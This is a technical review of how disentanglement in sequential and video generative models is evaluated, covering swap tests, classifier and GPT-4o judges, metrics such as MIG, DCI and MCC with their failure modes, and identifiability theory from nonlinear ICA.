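Separate accuracies for each label can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the judge finds each of the four attributes correct in 95% of swaps. All four are then correct in $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of swaps if the errors are independent, in 95% if the errors always fall on the same clips, and in 80% if they never do. Distinguishing these cases requires a joint score, which counts a clip as correct only when every label is correct.

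The joint score matters most when a model often gets only the action or only the person right. Gheisari and Genovesio tested action swaps on MHAD, a set of 861 videos of eight people. SPYL produced the right action in 45.54% of swaps, the best of the three methods they compared, and the right person in 40.59%. It got both right in only 16.83%, against 30.20% for DiViD. Some of SPYL's clips simply copied the motion source, so they had the right action even though the swap had failed.

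### Drawing one code from the prior

In a second version of the test, the tester encodes one real clip, keeps its static code, draws new dynamic codes from the prior and decodes them together. The character should stay the same while the action varies. If the tester instead keeps the dynamic codes and draws a new static code, the action should stay the same while the character varies. Unlike a swap between two real clips, this version also tests whether the prior produces usable codes.

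The first test on Sprites, which Li and Mandt reported in 2018, was of this kind. They also swapped codes between clips, but showed those results only as pictures. For the numerical results, they ran their classifier on the original and generated frames and counted how often its two predictions disagreed.

| Factor | Code kept from the clip | Code drawn from the prior | Labels that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
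| Skin colour | static | dynamic | 3.98% |
| Trousers | static | dynamic | 1.82% |
| Top | static | dynamic | 0.34% |
| Hairstyle | static | dynamic | 0.06% |
| Action | dynamic | static | 8.11% |

The 296 test characters and nine actions make 2,664 pairs of original and generated clips. If the kept code had carried no information about the factor, the labels would have disagreed in about 83% of cases for an attribute with six variants and 89% for the action, so the separation was good. If the errors were independent, about 94% of the characters kept all four attributes. The test slightly favours the model because the reference was the classifier's reading of the original frame, so misreading the original and generated frames in the same way counted as agreement.

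Later papers settled on a standard form of this test. Bai and colleagues kept the dynamic codes, drew a new static code and reported four numbers from the judge. Accuracy is the share of clips whose action the judge still recognises. $H(y|x)$ measures how uncertain the judge is about a single clip, and $H(y)$ measures how evenly its labels are spread over all clips. The Inception Score combines these two, and is high when the judge is sure of each clip and the labels vary between clips. The symbols are more reliable than the names for comparing papers, because Bai and colleagues call $H(y)$ the inter-entropy while Zisling and colleagues use that name for $H(y|x)$.

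This test no longer distinguishes good models on Sprites. In their comparison, Bai and colleagues reported accuracies from 90.73% for Li and Mandt's model to 99.99% for their own C-DSVAE. On MUG, a dataset of filmed faces, the same two models scored 54.29% and 81.16%, and DBSE later reached 86.90%.

None of the four numbers measures whether the resampled factor changed. On Sprites, $H(y)$ has a maximum of 2.197, the natural logarithm of nine, so $y$ must be the action, which the test holds fixed. A model that ignored its static code and returned every clip unchanged would therefore score almost perfectly on all four. To rule this out, the tester must also check that the static factor changed. Berman and colleagues did this for DBSE by counting how often a classifier still recognised the original person after the model received a random static code.

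### Many factors at once

Swapping whole codes cannot show whether a model separates, for example, hair from trousers. Multi-factor Sequential Disentanglement, a benchmark Barami and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, extends the test to individual factors. It covers six datasets, six methods and ten metrics.

Four of the six datasets are videos: Sprites, 3D Shapes (an object in a coloured room changes size and orientation) and two versions of dSprites (simple moving shapes). The other two are synthesised melodies and daily air-quality records from Beijing. The methods are a plain VAE for sequences, a β-VAE (which gives the KL term extra weight), a sparse autoencoder (which has a large code and a penalty that keeps most entries near zero), MGP-VAE (which models each factor's course over time as a random process), SKD and its successor SSM-SKD.

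Before anyone can exchange hair colour alone, they need to know which entries of the code hold it. The benchmark automates this mapping and offers two procedures:

- The predictor-based procedure trains one classifier per factor to predict its label from the code, then assigns to the factor the entries on which the classifier relied most.
- The swap-based procedure exchanges a group of entries between two clips, decodes the result and has a judge find which factor changed. It repeats this for many groups and penalises large ones.

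Barami and colleagues used the faster predictor-based procedure for all reported results. Replacing SKD's published mapping with the one from this procedure raised SKD's multi-factor swap score on Sprites from 0.69 to 0.70 and its sampling score from 0.67 to 0.71.

Four of the ten metrics use swapping and sampling. Two treat the code as a static and a dynamic part, as in the tests above. The other two freeze the entries for one factor at a time and replace all other entries, either with those of another clip or with new draws. The judge should then recognise the frozen factor every time and find the original values of the other factors only at chance level. Three more metrics track static factors over time in generated clips, and the last three, together called DCI, compare codes with known factors without decoding anything.

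A single number per dataset averages whichever metrics apply:

| Dataset | Labelled factors | Plain VAE | SKD | SSM-SKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprites | 5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| dSprites-Static | 6 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| dSprites-Dynamic | 6 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| dMelodies-WAV | 6 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| BMS Air Quality | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

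SSM-SKD, which the benchmark's own team designed, leads or ties throughout the benchmark. On Sprites, SKD and SSM-SKD both score 0.97 when the test swaps the whole static and dynamic parts, but when it swaps single factors, SKD falls to 0.70 while SSM-SKD scores 0.94. Testing only the two-part swap would have missed this difference.

The plain VAE scores 0.93 on 3D Shapes even though it has no mechanism for separating static from dynamic factors, so a specialised model's high score on that dataset is weak evidence for its design. The same VAE does badly on dSprites-Static, where its DCI modularity, which measures whether each part of the code affects only one factor, is 0.00.

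Yet even there its multi-factor swap score is 0.60, which suggests that the scale starts well above zero. Barami and colleagues describe this score as an average of two halves, one for recognising the frozen factor and one for how close the other factors come to chance. Let $a_{ij}$ be the rate at which the judge finds the original value of factor $j$ while the test freezes factor $i$, and $c_j$ the rate expected by chance. One formula that fits the description is

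$$S=\tfrac12\Big(\operatorname{mean}_i\,a_{ii}+\operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}\big(1-|a_{ij}-c_j|\big)\Big)$$

The six factors of dSprites-Static have between three and nine values each, and their average chance rate is about 0.20. If exchanging entries changed nothing in the picture, the first half of the score would be 1 and the second 0.20, which average to 0.60. If every exchange scrambled all six factors, the halves would be 0.20 and 1, with the same average. The VAE and the sparse autoencoder both score exactly 0.60. On the melodies, the same calculation gives 0.64, and four of the six methods score 0.63. A useless code would also score about 0.60 on dSprites-Dynamic, so the 0.67 that SSM-SKD gets there for multi-factor swaps is only about 0.07 above the score of a useless code.

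Barami and colleagues acknowledge that their swap and sampling scores are biased upwards. They propose rescaling every term to run from 0 to 1 and combining the two halves with a weighted geometric mean, which would be zero whenever either half is zero.

The metrics for steadiness over time raise the average further. One is how often a static label stays the same between neighbouring frames, and another is the share of frames with the clip's most common label. If a character's hair is brown for four frames and black for the next four, the first gives 6/7 and the second 1/2. The VAE scores 0.85 and 0.92 on these metrics for dSprites-Static, although no part of its code controls a single factor. Clips can be steady without being controllable, so the swap scores alone are a better measure of control than the average.

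The benchmark also gives a standard error for each score, mostly a few thousandths. These errors come from five evaluation runs, so they do not measure how much the score would change if someone retrained the model.

### A vision-language model as judge

A trained classifier needs labels for the factors being tested, and most footage has none. Barami and colleagues instead use a vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in four steps.

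The vision-language model first compares many pairs of clips and describes the differences, such as blue hair in one and red in the other. A language model groups these descriptions into factors, and the user can discard those that rarely differ, for instance in fewer than 10% of comparisons. The vision-language model then lists a few possible values for each factor and labels every clip by multiple choice from these lists. It later labels generated clips the same way.

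To test the labels, Barami and colleagues labelled 100 clips of talking faces from the VoxCelebOne interviews by hand and compared the results:

| Factor | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Sex | 1.00 |
| Glasses | 0.99 |
| Facial hair | 0.95 |
| Background colour | 0.92 |
| Skin colour | 0.89 |
| Hair colour | 0.84 |
| Earrings | 0.82 |
| Hairstyle | 0.81 |
| Lighting | 0.72 |
| Age group | 0.65 |
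| Shirt colour | 0.63 |

With 100 clips, each of the lower figures could easily be off by five points or more. Barami and colleagues attribute the weak results for lighting and shirt colour to visual ambiguity, which affects people too. The lists of possible labels probably also contribute. The shirt colours include "dark" and "light" as well as "blue" and "maroon", so a navy shirt has two defensible labels, and the lighting in a scene can be both "bright" and "natural". A stronger model than GPT-4o might misread fewer clips, but it would still have to choose between overlapping labels.

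Errors of this size limit how high any model can score. The pipeline found six factors by itself: background, hairstyle, hair colour, sex, lighting and shirt colour. If the judge's errors are independent, it agrees with a person on all six in about 28% of clips. Even a model that swapped codes perfectly could hardly score higher than that on a test of all six together.

The judge can still be good enough to rank methods. Barami and colleagues scored all six methods on Sprites and 3D Shapes twice, once with true labels and once with the vision-language model throughout, and averaged the multi-factor swap score with the DCI scores. Scores dropped sharply with the model. SSM-SKD's swap score, for example, fell from 0.94 to 0.76 on Sprites and from 0.93 to 0.74 on 3D Shapes. The order of the methods stayed the same on Sprites. On 3D Shapes the best two and the worst kept their places, but SKD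 rose from fifth to third. So the automatic judge can tell strong methods from weak ones on clean synthetic clips, but its absolute scores mean little when compared with another judge's.

### What swap tests miss

A swap test can only measure factors for which its judge has labels. In one of Gheisari and Genovesio's MHAD examples, the clip that supplied the person also showed a chair. SPYL and DBSE included the chair in the new clip, and DiViD left it out. Gheisari and Genovesio count this in DiViD's favour, since the chair has nothing to do with the borrowed action. But the chair did not move, so under the usual definition it belongs to the static code, and a swap should have kept it. The test has labels only for the person and the action, so its scores cannot settle the matter, and a model could lose the furniture, lighting and clothing colour without affecting its score.

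Misclassifying a factor as static or dynamic is as harmful as a missing label. The benchmark lists shirt colour in the VoxCelebOne clips as a dynamic factor, so a model would lose points for keeping each speaker's shirt colour in the static code, where most people would expect it.

Judges also make mistakes on generated frames that they would not make on real ones. Zisling and colleagues investigated this after DiffSDA scored 81.15% on the MUG faces, below DBSE's 86.90%, although it reproduced the faces far more accurately. They found swapped clips that showed the right person and visibly had the expression from the source clip, but that the judge labeled with a different expression. They then retrieved real footage of the same person making the expected expression and the one the judge chose, and the generated face looked more like the expected one. The judge was over 99% accurate on real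 test clips. Zisling and colleagues concluded that it relied partly on the person's identity, so it misclassified expressions transferred from one person's face to another's.

Their only evidence is two examples, which show that such errors occur but not how common they are. But a different measurement on the same faces reverses the ranking. The keypoint error after a swap was 0.802 for DiffSDA and 1.118 for DBSE. Zisling and colleagues pair the keypoint error with a distance between face-recognition features, which measures whether the person stayed the same.

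Both measurements work on unlabelled footage, but they have their own faults. Keypoint positions depend on the shape of the face as well as its expression, so Zisling and colleagues tested every method on the same fixed list of pairs. A model that copied the clip supplying the movement would also get a nearly perfect keypoint score, so the two distances need to be read together, as the accuracies for person and action do.

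Frames unlike anything in the training data are harder still to judge. Li and Mandt's model produced a hairstyle that no Sprites character has, and characters turning from left to right, an action that appears in no training clip. Their classifier had to give every frame one of nine action labels, and its output for such clips jumped from one label to another. A low score for such a clip may mean that the codes failed to separate or that the classifier had no correct label to choose. It is unclear whether the vision-language judge can label these clips reliably, because its comparison with human labels used only real clips.

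Pictures of swaps don't depend on the judge, but they can be selected to look good. Most papers show only a few rows of frames, and a model with many factors and some randomness in its output will produce a few good rows by chance. Barami and colleagues recommend using pictures to diagnose failures and to supplement the scores. In one of their figures, MGP-VAE turns a character's hair green when it should be purple, an error that readers can see at once but would miss in an average score. Choosing a fixed or random list of pairs before anyone has seen the output removes most of this selection bias.

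The last weakness is that the evaluation needs labels. The methods in the benchmark learn without them, which is much of their appeal, but the predictor-based mapping needs the true labels to find which entries hold the hair colour. Barami and colleagues also used labels to choose the settings. For each method and dataset, they tried around 100 combinations and kept the one that scored best on validation clips after the mapping. The results show how well a labelled search can find separate factors in the code, but not that someone with only unlabelled clips could have found the same entries or picked the same settings.

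The two-part test needs no mapping because the model's design fixes which code is static, but labels can still influence which version of the model is chosen. Bai and colleagues, for instance, kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Gheisari and Genovesio avoided such tuning, and without it, labels are used mainly to grade the output at the end.

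## Scoring how well codes match known factors

A swap test examines the decoder's output. Other scores compare the encoder's output with the true value of each factor, without using the decoder. They can therefore catch leaks that a swap test misses, such as when a code meant for another factor contains skin colour information that the decoder ignores.

The scores can also detect a code whose parts are independent but match no known factor, such as the arithmetic code for Sprites outfits. Taken alone, its first entry carries no information about either garment, and its second shows only whether the top's number is odd or even. This code scores 0.19 out of 1 on the mutual information gap, explained below.

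Most of the scores build a table that relates every factor to every latent variable, then reduce the table to one number (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores instead use samples in which the tester holds one factor fixed.

### Holding one factor fixed

For the BetaVAE score, the tester picks a factor, such as hairstyle, and draws pairs of samples that share it but vary randomly in everything else. The tester encodes each pair, takes the absolute difference between the two codes entry by entry, and averages these differences over 64 pairs. Entries that encode hairstyle should differ least. A linear classifier learns to identify the shared factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. Locatello and colleagues train the classifier on 10,000 averages and test it on 5,000.

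To compute the FactorVAE score, the tester draws 64 samples that share the same value of one factor and finds the latent that varies least among them, relative to its variation over the whole dataset. After many rounds, the tester assigns each latent to the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The score is the share of rounds in which this assignment gives the right factor.

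The BetaVAE score's linear classifier can use combinations of latents, but the FactorVAE rule cannot. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Disentanglement* with codes they built by formula, so that they knew what each latent held. In one code, every latent was an equal mix of two factors, and every factor was spread over two latents. The BetaVAE score was still perfect, because fixing a factor makes its pair of latents vary less, and the classifier learns which pair goes with which factor. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports a similar gap for a code with rotated axes. Its BetaVAE score was 0.96, but its FactorVAE score was 0.34, about the same as a random code's 0.33.

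### One table, several scores

Suppose a model has three latents and the clips differ in two factors, position and size. Each cell below gives the mutual information between a factor and a latent, divided by the factor's entropy (the uncertainty about its value before seeing the code). A value of 1 means the latent determines the factor, and 0 means it carries no information about the factor.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
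|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Size | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the best latent for each factor, subtracts the runner-up and averages over the $M$ factors:

$$\mathrm{MIG}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{I(v_i;z_{\text{best}})-I(v_i;z_{\text{second}})}{H(v_i)}$$

where $v_i$ is a factor and $H(v_i)$ its entropy. Here the gaps are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for position and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 for size, so MIG is 0.65. SAP, or separated attribute predictability, takes the same kind of gap in a table of prediction scores. For a continuous factor, each cell is the share of the factor's variance that a linear regression on that one latent explains.

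DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. For each factor, the tester trains a predictor on the whole code, often a set of boosted decision trees, and records how much the predictor relied on each latent. These importances $R_{ij}$ form the table. The disentanglement of latent $j$ depends on how its importance divides among the factors:

$$D_j=1+\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}$$

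If the cells above were importances, 82% of latent 1's total would be for position and 18% for size, giving $D_1=0.32$. Latent 2's total would be 12.5% position and 87.5% size, giving 0.46. Latent 3's would be entirely size, giving 1. The overall score is the average of these three, weighted by each latent's share of all importance (0.55, 0.40 and 0.05), which is about 0.41.

Completeness applies the same formula along the rows and measures whether one latent is enough for each factor. Informativeness is the predictors' accuracy, which isn't in the table. Barami and colleagues call the three properties modularity, compactness and explicitness.

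A separate score, also called modularity, works from mutual information. For each latent it takes the best-matching factor and penalises the squares of the other cells in the column:

$$1-\frac{\sum_{i\neq\text{best}}I(v_i;z_j)^2}{(M-1)\,I(v_{\text{best}};z_j)^2}$$

If both factors have the same entropy, the three latents get 0.95, 0.98 and 1.00, and the average is 0.98.

| Score | What the cells stand for | Result | What lowers it |
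|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | Mutual information | 0.65 | A second latent that holds the same factor |
| SAP | Variance explained by one latent | 0.65 | A second latent that holds the same factor |
| DCI disentanglement | Importance | 0.41 | A latent that serves several factors |
| DCI completeness | Importance | 0.49 | A factor spread over several latents |
| Modularity | Mutual information | 0.98 | A latent that serves several factors |

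The scores range from 0.41 to 0.98 even when computed from identical numbers, and a real code would produce a different table for each score. DCI disentanglement and modularity are meant to measure the same property, but modularity squares the cells, so small ones contribute almost nothing, and it counts the nearly empty latent 3 as much as latent 1. A latent with mutual information of 0.01 with position and 0.005 with size is practically noise, but it would get a modularity score of 0.75.

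Trained models also score differently depending on the metric. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (Klindt, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compares three methods, each trained ten times on pairs of images from dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. The paper's own method, SlowVAE, had the highest average MIG (28.3 out of 100) but the lowest modularity (86.9). Another method, PCL, scored 99.7 on modularity but 16.0 on MIG and 6.0 on SAP.

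Suppose one latent stores position plus size and another stores position minus size. Both carry the same information about position, so the gap is zero. The same holds for size, so MIG is 0 even though the two latents together determine both factors exactly. MIG is also 0 for a code that keeps the factors apart but stores each one more than once. Carbonneau and colleagues found that MIG and SAP were both 0 with two copies and with four. DCI with a random forest, another predictor built from decision trees, gave these duplicated codes a perfect 1.0 for disentanglement, while completeness fell to 0.7 with two copies and 0.4 with four. A MIG of 0 can therefore mean that the factors are mixed, duplicated, or missing.

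### Correlation for continuous factors

The standard implementations of these scores expect factors with a limited set of values, such as six hairstyles. For continuous factors, Klindt and colleagues used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a standard score in research on independent component analysis, which tries to recover separate signals from mixtures of them. The tester computes the correlation between every factor and every latent, ignoring the sign, and gives each factor a latent of its own so that the total is as large as possible. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark that includes video, writes it as

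$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\mathrm{corr}(v_i,z_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $\pi$ assigns a different latent to each factor. If the cells of the worked table were correlations, the best assignment would pair position with latent 1 and size with latent 2, and MCC would be 0.80.

The type of correlation determines which differences between a latent and its factor the score ignores. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) lists three versions of the score. Pearson correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it ignores any distortion that preserves order. A version based on the randomized dependence coefficient ignores any nonlinear distortion of a single latent.

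Papers often report MCC together with $R^2$, the share of each factor's variance that a regression on all the latents explains. $R^2$ doesn't penalise mixing, because the regression can undo it. If position and size are independent and have equal variance, a code that stores their sum and difference has an $R^2$ of 1 and an MCC of 0.71.

Papers can use the same score name for different calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines MCC as the average, over factors, of the best $R^2$ that a small network achieves from any single latent. Under this definition, one latent can be the best for two factors. For example, a latent that numbered the 36 Sprites outfits from 0 to 35 could get nearly full marks for both tops and trousers if the network learned to divide by six. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) calculates DCI scores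 from a table of correlations, without using predictors.

### Sound codes with low scores

Klindt and colleagues plotted the latents of their dSprites models against the true factors and found that some of the low scores came from the labels. A square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, but the dataset labels its rotation from 0 to 360 degrees, so identical images have different labels and no encoder can tell them apart. A latent that perfectly tracked a square's visible angle, restarting every 90 degrees, would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the label. For an ellipse, which looks the same after a 180-degree turn, the correlation would be 0.5.

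Categories cause a similar problem. The dataset numbers its three shapes, and the correlation depends on the order of those numbers. SlowVAE separated hearts, ellipses and squares more cleanly than PCL did, but its correlation for shape was much lower because it placed the shapes along the latent in a different order from the labels. With three equally common shapes, any order other than the labels' own or its reverse gives a correlation of 0.5. Klindt and colleagues suggest trying every order of the labels and keeping the highest correlation. That takes only six tries for three shapes, but it is impractical for Cars3D, an image dataset with 183 categories.

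Rotation is also circular, which causes a problem even for a heart that looks different at every angle. A heart at 359 degrees looks almost the same as one at 1 degree, but their labels are at opposite ends of the scale. Two latents can represent the circle without a break, one for the sine of the angle and one for the cosine. Carbonneau and colleagues scored such a code and found a MIG of 0.0, a SAP of 0.6 and a DCI disentanglement of 1.0. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, spread each factor over more and more latents in this way. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although the factors remained fully recoverable. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024), whose codes also spread each factor over many numbers, proposes judging codes by the decoded picture instead, as swap tests do.

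Labels can also be incomplete or redundant. If testers have labels for only some of the factors in the clips, the latents that encode the rest look like noise. Carbonneau and colleagues found that this lowers the modularity score of a perfect code but leaves most other scores, including DCI, unchanged. Redundant labels are harder to handle. The apparent size of a filmed object depends on its true size and its distance, so a code that stores both loses no information by omitting apparent size. Joshi and colleagues found that $R^2$ and DCI can be used to detect a redundant factor that depends on one other factor, but that no current score can be used to detect one that depends on two or more.

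Researchers disagree about whether a rotated code deserves a low score. Carbonneau and colleagues consider a rotated copy of a perfect code still disentangled, and think a good scoring method should find the right axes before measuring. But for someone who wants interpretable latents, the low score is correct, because nobody can name the latents of a rotated code one by one, as with the rotated axes for wall and floor colour. A low MIG with an $R^2$ near 1 shows that the code contains the information and that labels could be used to find better axes.

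### Poor codes with high scores

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) required a score to be high for every disentangled code and low for every entangled one, and concluded that the conventional scores met neither requirement. Joshi and colleagues have since worked out when such failures occur. Like Carbonneau and colleagues, they built their codes by formula, so the errors they found come from the scores, not from training a model.

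Correlated factors inflate MCC. If one latent stores three parts position to two parts size and another stores two parts position to three parts size, MCC is 0.83 when the factors are independent and vary equally. When position and size have a correlation of 0.9, the same code gets 0.98, because a latent that follows size now follows position almost as well. Joshi and colleagues prove that MCC approaches 1 for such mixed codes as the correlation between factors approaches 1 or −1. Klindt and colleagues found dependencies between factors in filmed video, where movement tends to change an object's position and apparent size together. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) gives an example with causally related factors in which MCC is exactly 1 even though the code still mixes two of them.

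DCI disentanglement can score codes too low. Joshi and colleagues found that it fell close to zero for codes that mixed correlated factors, so a code with all the information scored about the same as a useless one.

A code can also lose most of the factors without lowering MCC, because some implementations average only over the matched pairs when there are fewer latents than factors. Joshi and colleagues obtained an MCC of 1.0 for a code that kept one factor out of ten. Dividing by all ten factors would give 0.1, and $R^2$ was also roughly 0.1.

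When a code has many latents and there are few labelled samples, some latent will correlate with each factor by chance, and the matching step will select it. Joshi and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with two samples per latent, and they consider MCC unreliable with fewer than about ten. A code similar in size to DiffSDA's, with 512 static numbers and 12 for each of ten frames, has 632 latents, so it would need more than 6,000 labelled clips. The 100 clips that Barami and colleagues labelled by hand would be far too few.

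The DCI disentanglement score rises with the number of latents, even when every latent is a mixture of factors. For linearly mixed codes, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor to about 0.80 with ten. With more mixtures available, the trees that predict the factors can presumably find some that depend mostly on one factor.

### What to report

Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round score, because it measures the three properties separately and handles nonlinear relations. It is also by far the slowest score they tested and needs careful tuning. When they used DCI with a lasso regression, which pushes small weights to zero, codes of pure noise scored above 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. DCI disentanglement also rises with the number of latents, an effect they did not test, so it can mislead when used to compare models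 with codes of different lengths.

They also advise scoring each factor separately, since an average can hide one factor that failed completely, and repeating the measurement to show how much it varies. As an easy control, Joshi and colleagues also score a random code of the same length on the same number of samples. If the random code scores 0.6, a trained model's 0.7 means little. Their results come from continuous factors and deterministic encoders, so they may not carry over exactly to a VAE trained on Sprites, which has discrete attributes.

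*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) proposes another replacement, EDI, on the grounds that the field still lacks a reliable, unified score. Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 versions of one model by each score and found that the choice of score would have changed which version a user picked. Locatello and colleagues compared scores across thousands of models and found that the scores agreed only in part.

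### Stretching the scores to video

These scores require one list of numbers per sample, but a video model produces a list for every frame. One solution is to treat each frame as a sample. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) does this by stacking all the time steps of a trajectory before computing MCC and $R^2$.

When testers pool frames from many clips, a latent can score well without following movement. Suppose 90% of the variance in position is between clips, because objects start in different places and then move only a little. A latent that stored each clip's average position and stayed constant within the clip would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95, with the true position. Subtracting each clip's average from the factor and the latent before correlating them would reveal the problem. Frames from one clip are also not independent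 samples. A hundred clips of ten frames give 1,000 rows but at most 100 independent values of hair colour, so chance correlations are larger than they would be with 1,000 independent frames.

Testers can also flatten the code by joining all its frames into one list. With 16 numbers per frame and 8 frames, the list has 128 entries. If every frame holds a copy of the skin colour, MIG for skin colour is 0 and completeness is 0.57. Those low scores are fair for a static factor that has leaked into the per-frame code. But an action such as slashing takes several frames to show, so its information has to spread over many entries, and flattening lowers its completeness simply because it is dynamic.

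Barami and colleagues flatten the code and average it across time steps before they train the DCI predictors. Averaging preserves whatever stays constant but can cancel movement. An arm that swings forward and back may have the same average code as one that swings back and forward, even if the code tracked both perfectly in every frame. A low informativeness score for a dynamic factor may therefore come from the averaging rather than the model.

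They also score groups of entries, one group per factor, instead of only single entries. This suits factors that need several numbers, such as an angle stored as a sine and a cosine. But the groups come from the benchmark's label-based mapping, and the score ignores their size. Twenty entries that together encode hairstyle can get the same disentanglement score as a single entry, though a person could name and adjust the single entry far more easily.

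These scores can rank the same models differently from swap tests. In Barami and colleagues' averages over datasets, SKD ranked first of six methods on swaps of the whole static and dynamic parts (0.87) but last on DCI disentanglement (0.14). The low DCI score is consistent with SKD's drop in performance on single-factor swaps of Sprites.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports an even wider gap between two scores of the same code, on simulated robot videos with 57 dynamic factors. A contrastive method reached an $R^2$ of 0.92 but an MCC of only 0.36. A regression on the whole code could recover most of the robot's changing state, but few factors had their own latent.

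## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the right factors or the right run

Swap tests and scores both need labels, or a judge trained with labels. Without them, a builder can only hope that a model that reproduces the clips well has also found the factors behind them. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no amount of unlabelled footage can guarantee this on its own. They then trained more than 12,000 image models and found no reliable way to tell without labels which ones had found the right factors.

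### Two models that produce the same pictures

Suppose a model draws pictures of a ball from two independent latent variables, $z_1$ for brightness and $z_2$ for size, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new latent variables:

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The joint density of the original pair is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians.

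A second decoder can rotate its input back by 45 degrees and then apply the original decoder, $D$. It draws exactly the same balls as $D$, just as often. But raising $\hat z_1$ by one unit in the second model makes the ball 0.71 units brighter and 0.71 units smaller, and raising $\hat z_2$ makes it brighter and larger, so neither entry stands for brightness or size alone.

A plain rotation works only because the Gaussian is round. Two independent latents spread evenly between 0 and 1 fill a square, and rotating a square gives a diamond, where an extreme value of one entry forces the other towards the middle. The rotated entries would then be dependent, which would give the rotation away. Locatello and colleagues get around this by making the distribution round first:

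1. Replace each latent by its percentile, the share of its distribution that lies below the current value. Percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution was.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard Gaussian value with the same percentile.
3. Rotate.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

In symbols, with $F$ for the percentile map, $\Phi$ for the Gaussian percentile function and $A$ for the rotation,

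$$f(z)=F^{-1}\big(\Phi\big(A\,\Phi^{-1}(F(z))\big)\big)$$

Suppose two independent latents, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, have the values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding standard Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, which map back to 0.82 and 0.82. If the second latent rises to 0.9 while the first stays the same, the rotated pair maps back to 0.50 and 0.97 instead. Changing one latent changes both new entries, yet over the whole dataset the new entries are also independent and evenly spread.

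The theorem states this for any number of latents from two upwards. If they are independent and have a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$ and

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

at almost every point. In other words, every new latent responds to every old one. With two latents, any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees will do.

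A method that learns from pictures alone receives the same data whether brightness and size or the rotated pair generated them. If its code is disentangled with respect to brightness and size, it is entangled with respect to the rotated pair, and collecting more pictures does not help to tell which pair is the right one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with supervised learning, where even copying the labels of the nearest examples becomes reliable as the data grow without limit.

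### An old problem in statistics

The property missing here is called identifiability. A model is identifiable if two different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the failure with a simulated coin. A program draws a Gaussian number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and prints heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of tosses can distinguish a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and standard deviation of 4, since both give heads 69% of the time.

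The rotation problem appeared decades ago in factor analysis, which explains observed variables as linear mixtures of a few Gaussian factors. Any rotation of the factors fits the data equally well if the mixing matrix rotates to compensate. Independent component analysis (ICA) solves this for linear mixtures by assuming that the factors are independent and not Gaussian. A mixture of independent variables is, loosely speaking, closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the observed variables recovers the factors, up to order and scale.

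That fix fails when the mixing can be nonlinear, as it is in a neural decoder. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal version 1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing is unrestricted. Their construction implies that any observed variable could count as an independent component, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd.

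The recipe, usually credited to Darmois, is easy to apply to video frames. Take the brightness of the top left pixel as the first component. For the second, take the pixel next to it and compute its percentile among all frames whose top left pixel is equally bright. That percentile spreads evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first pixel's value, so the two are independent. The general step, which *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) writes out, is

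$$g_i(x)=P(X_i\le x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Continuing pixel by pixel gives a set of independent components from which a decoder can rebuild every frame. Starting from a different pixel gives a different set. Independence alone is therefore not enough to exclude a component such as the top left pixel, which nobody would call a factor of variation.

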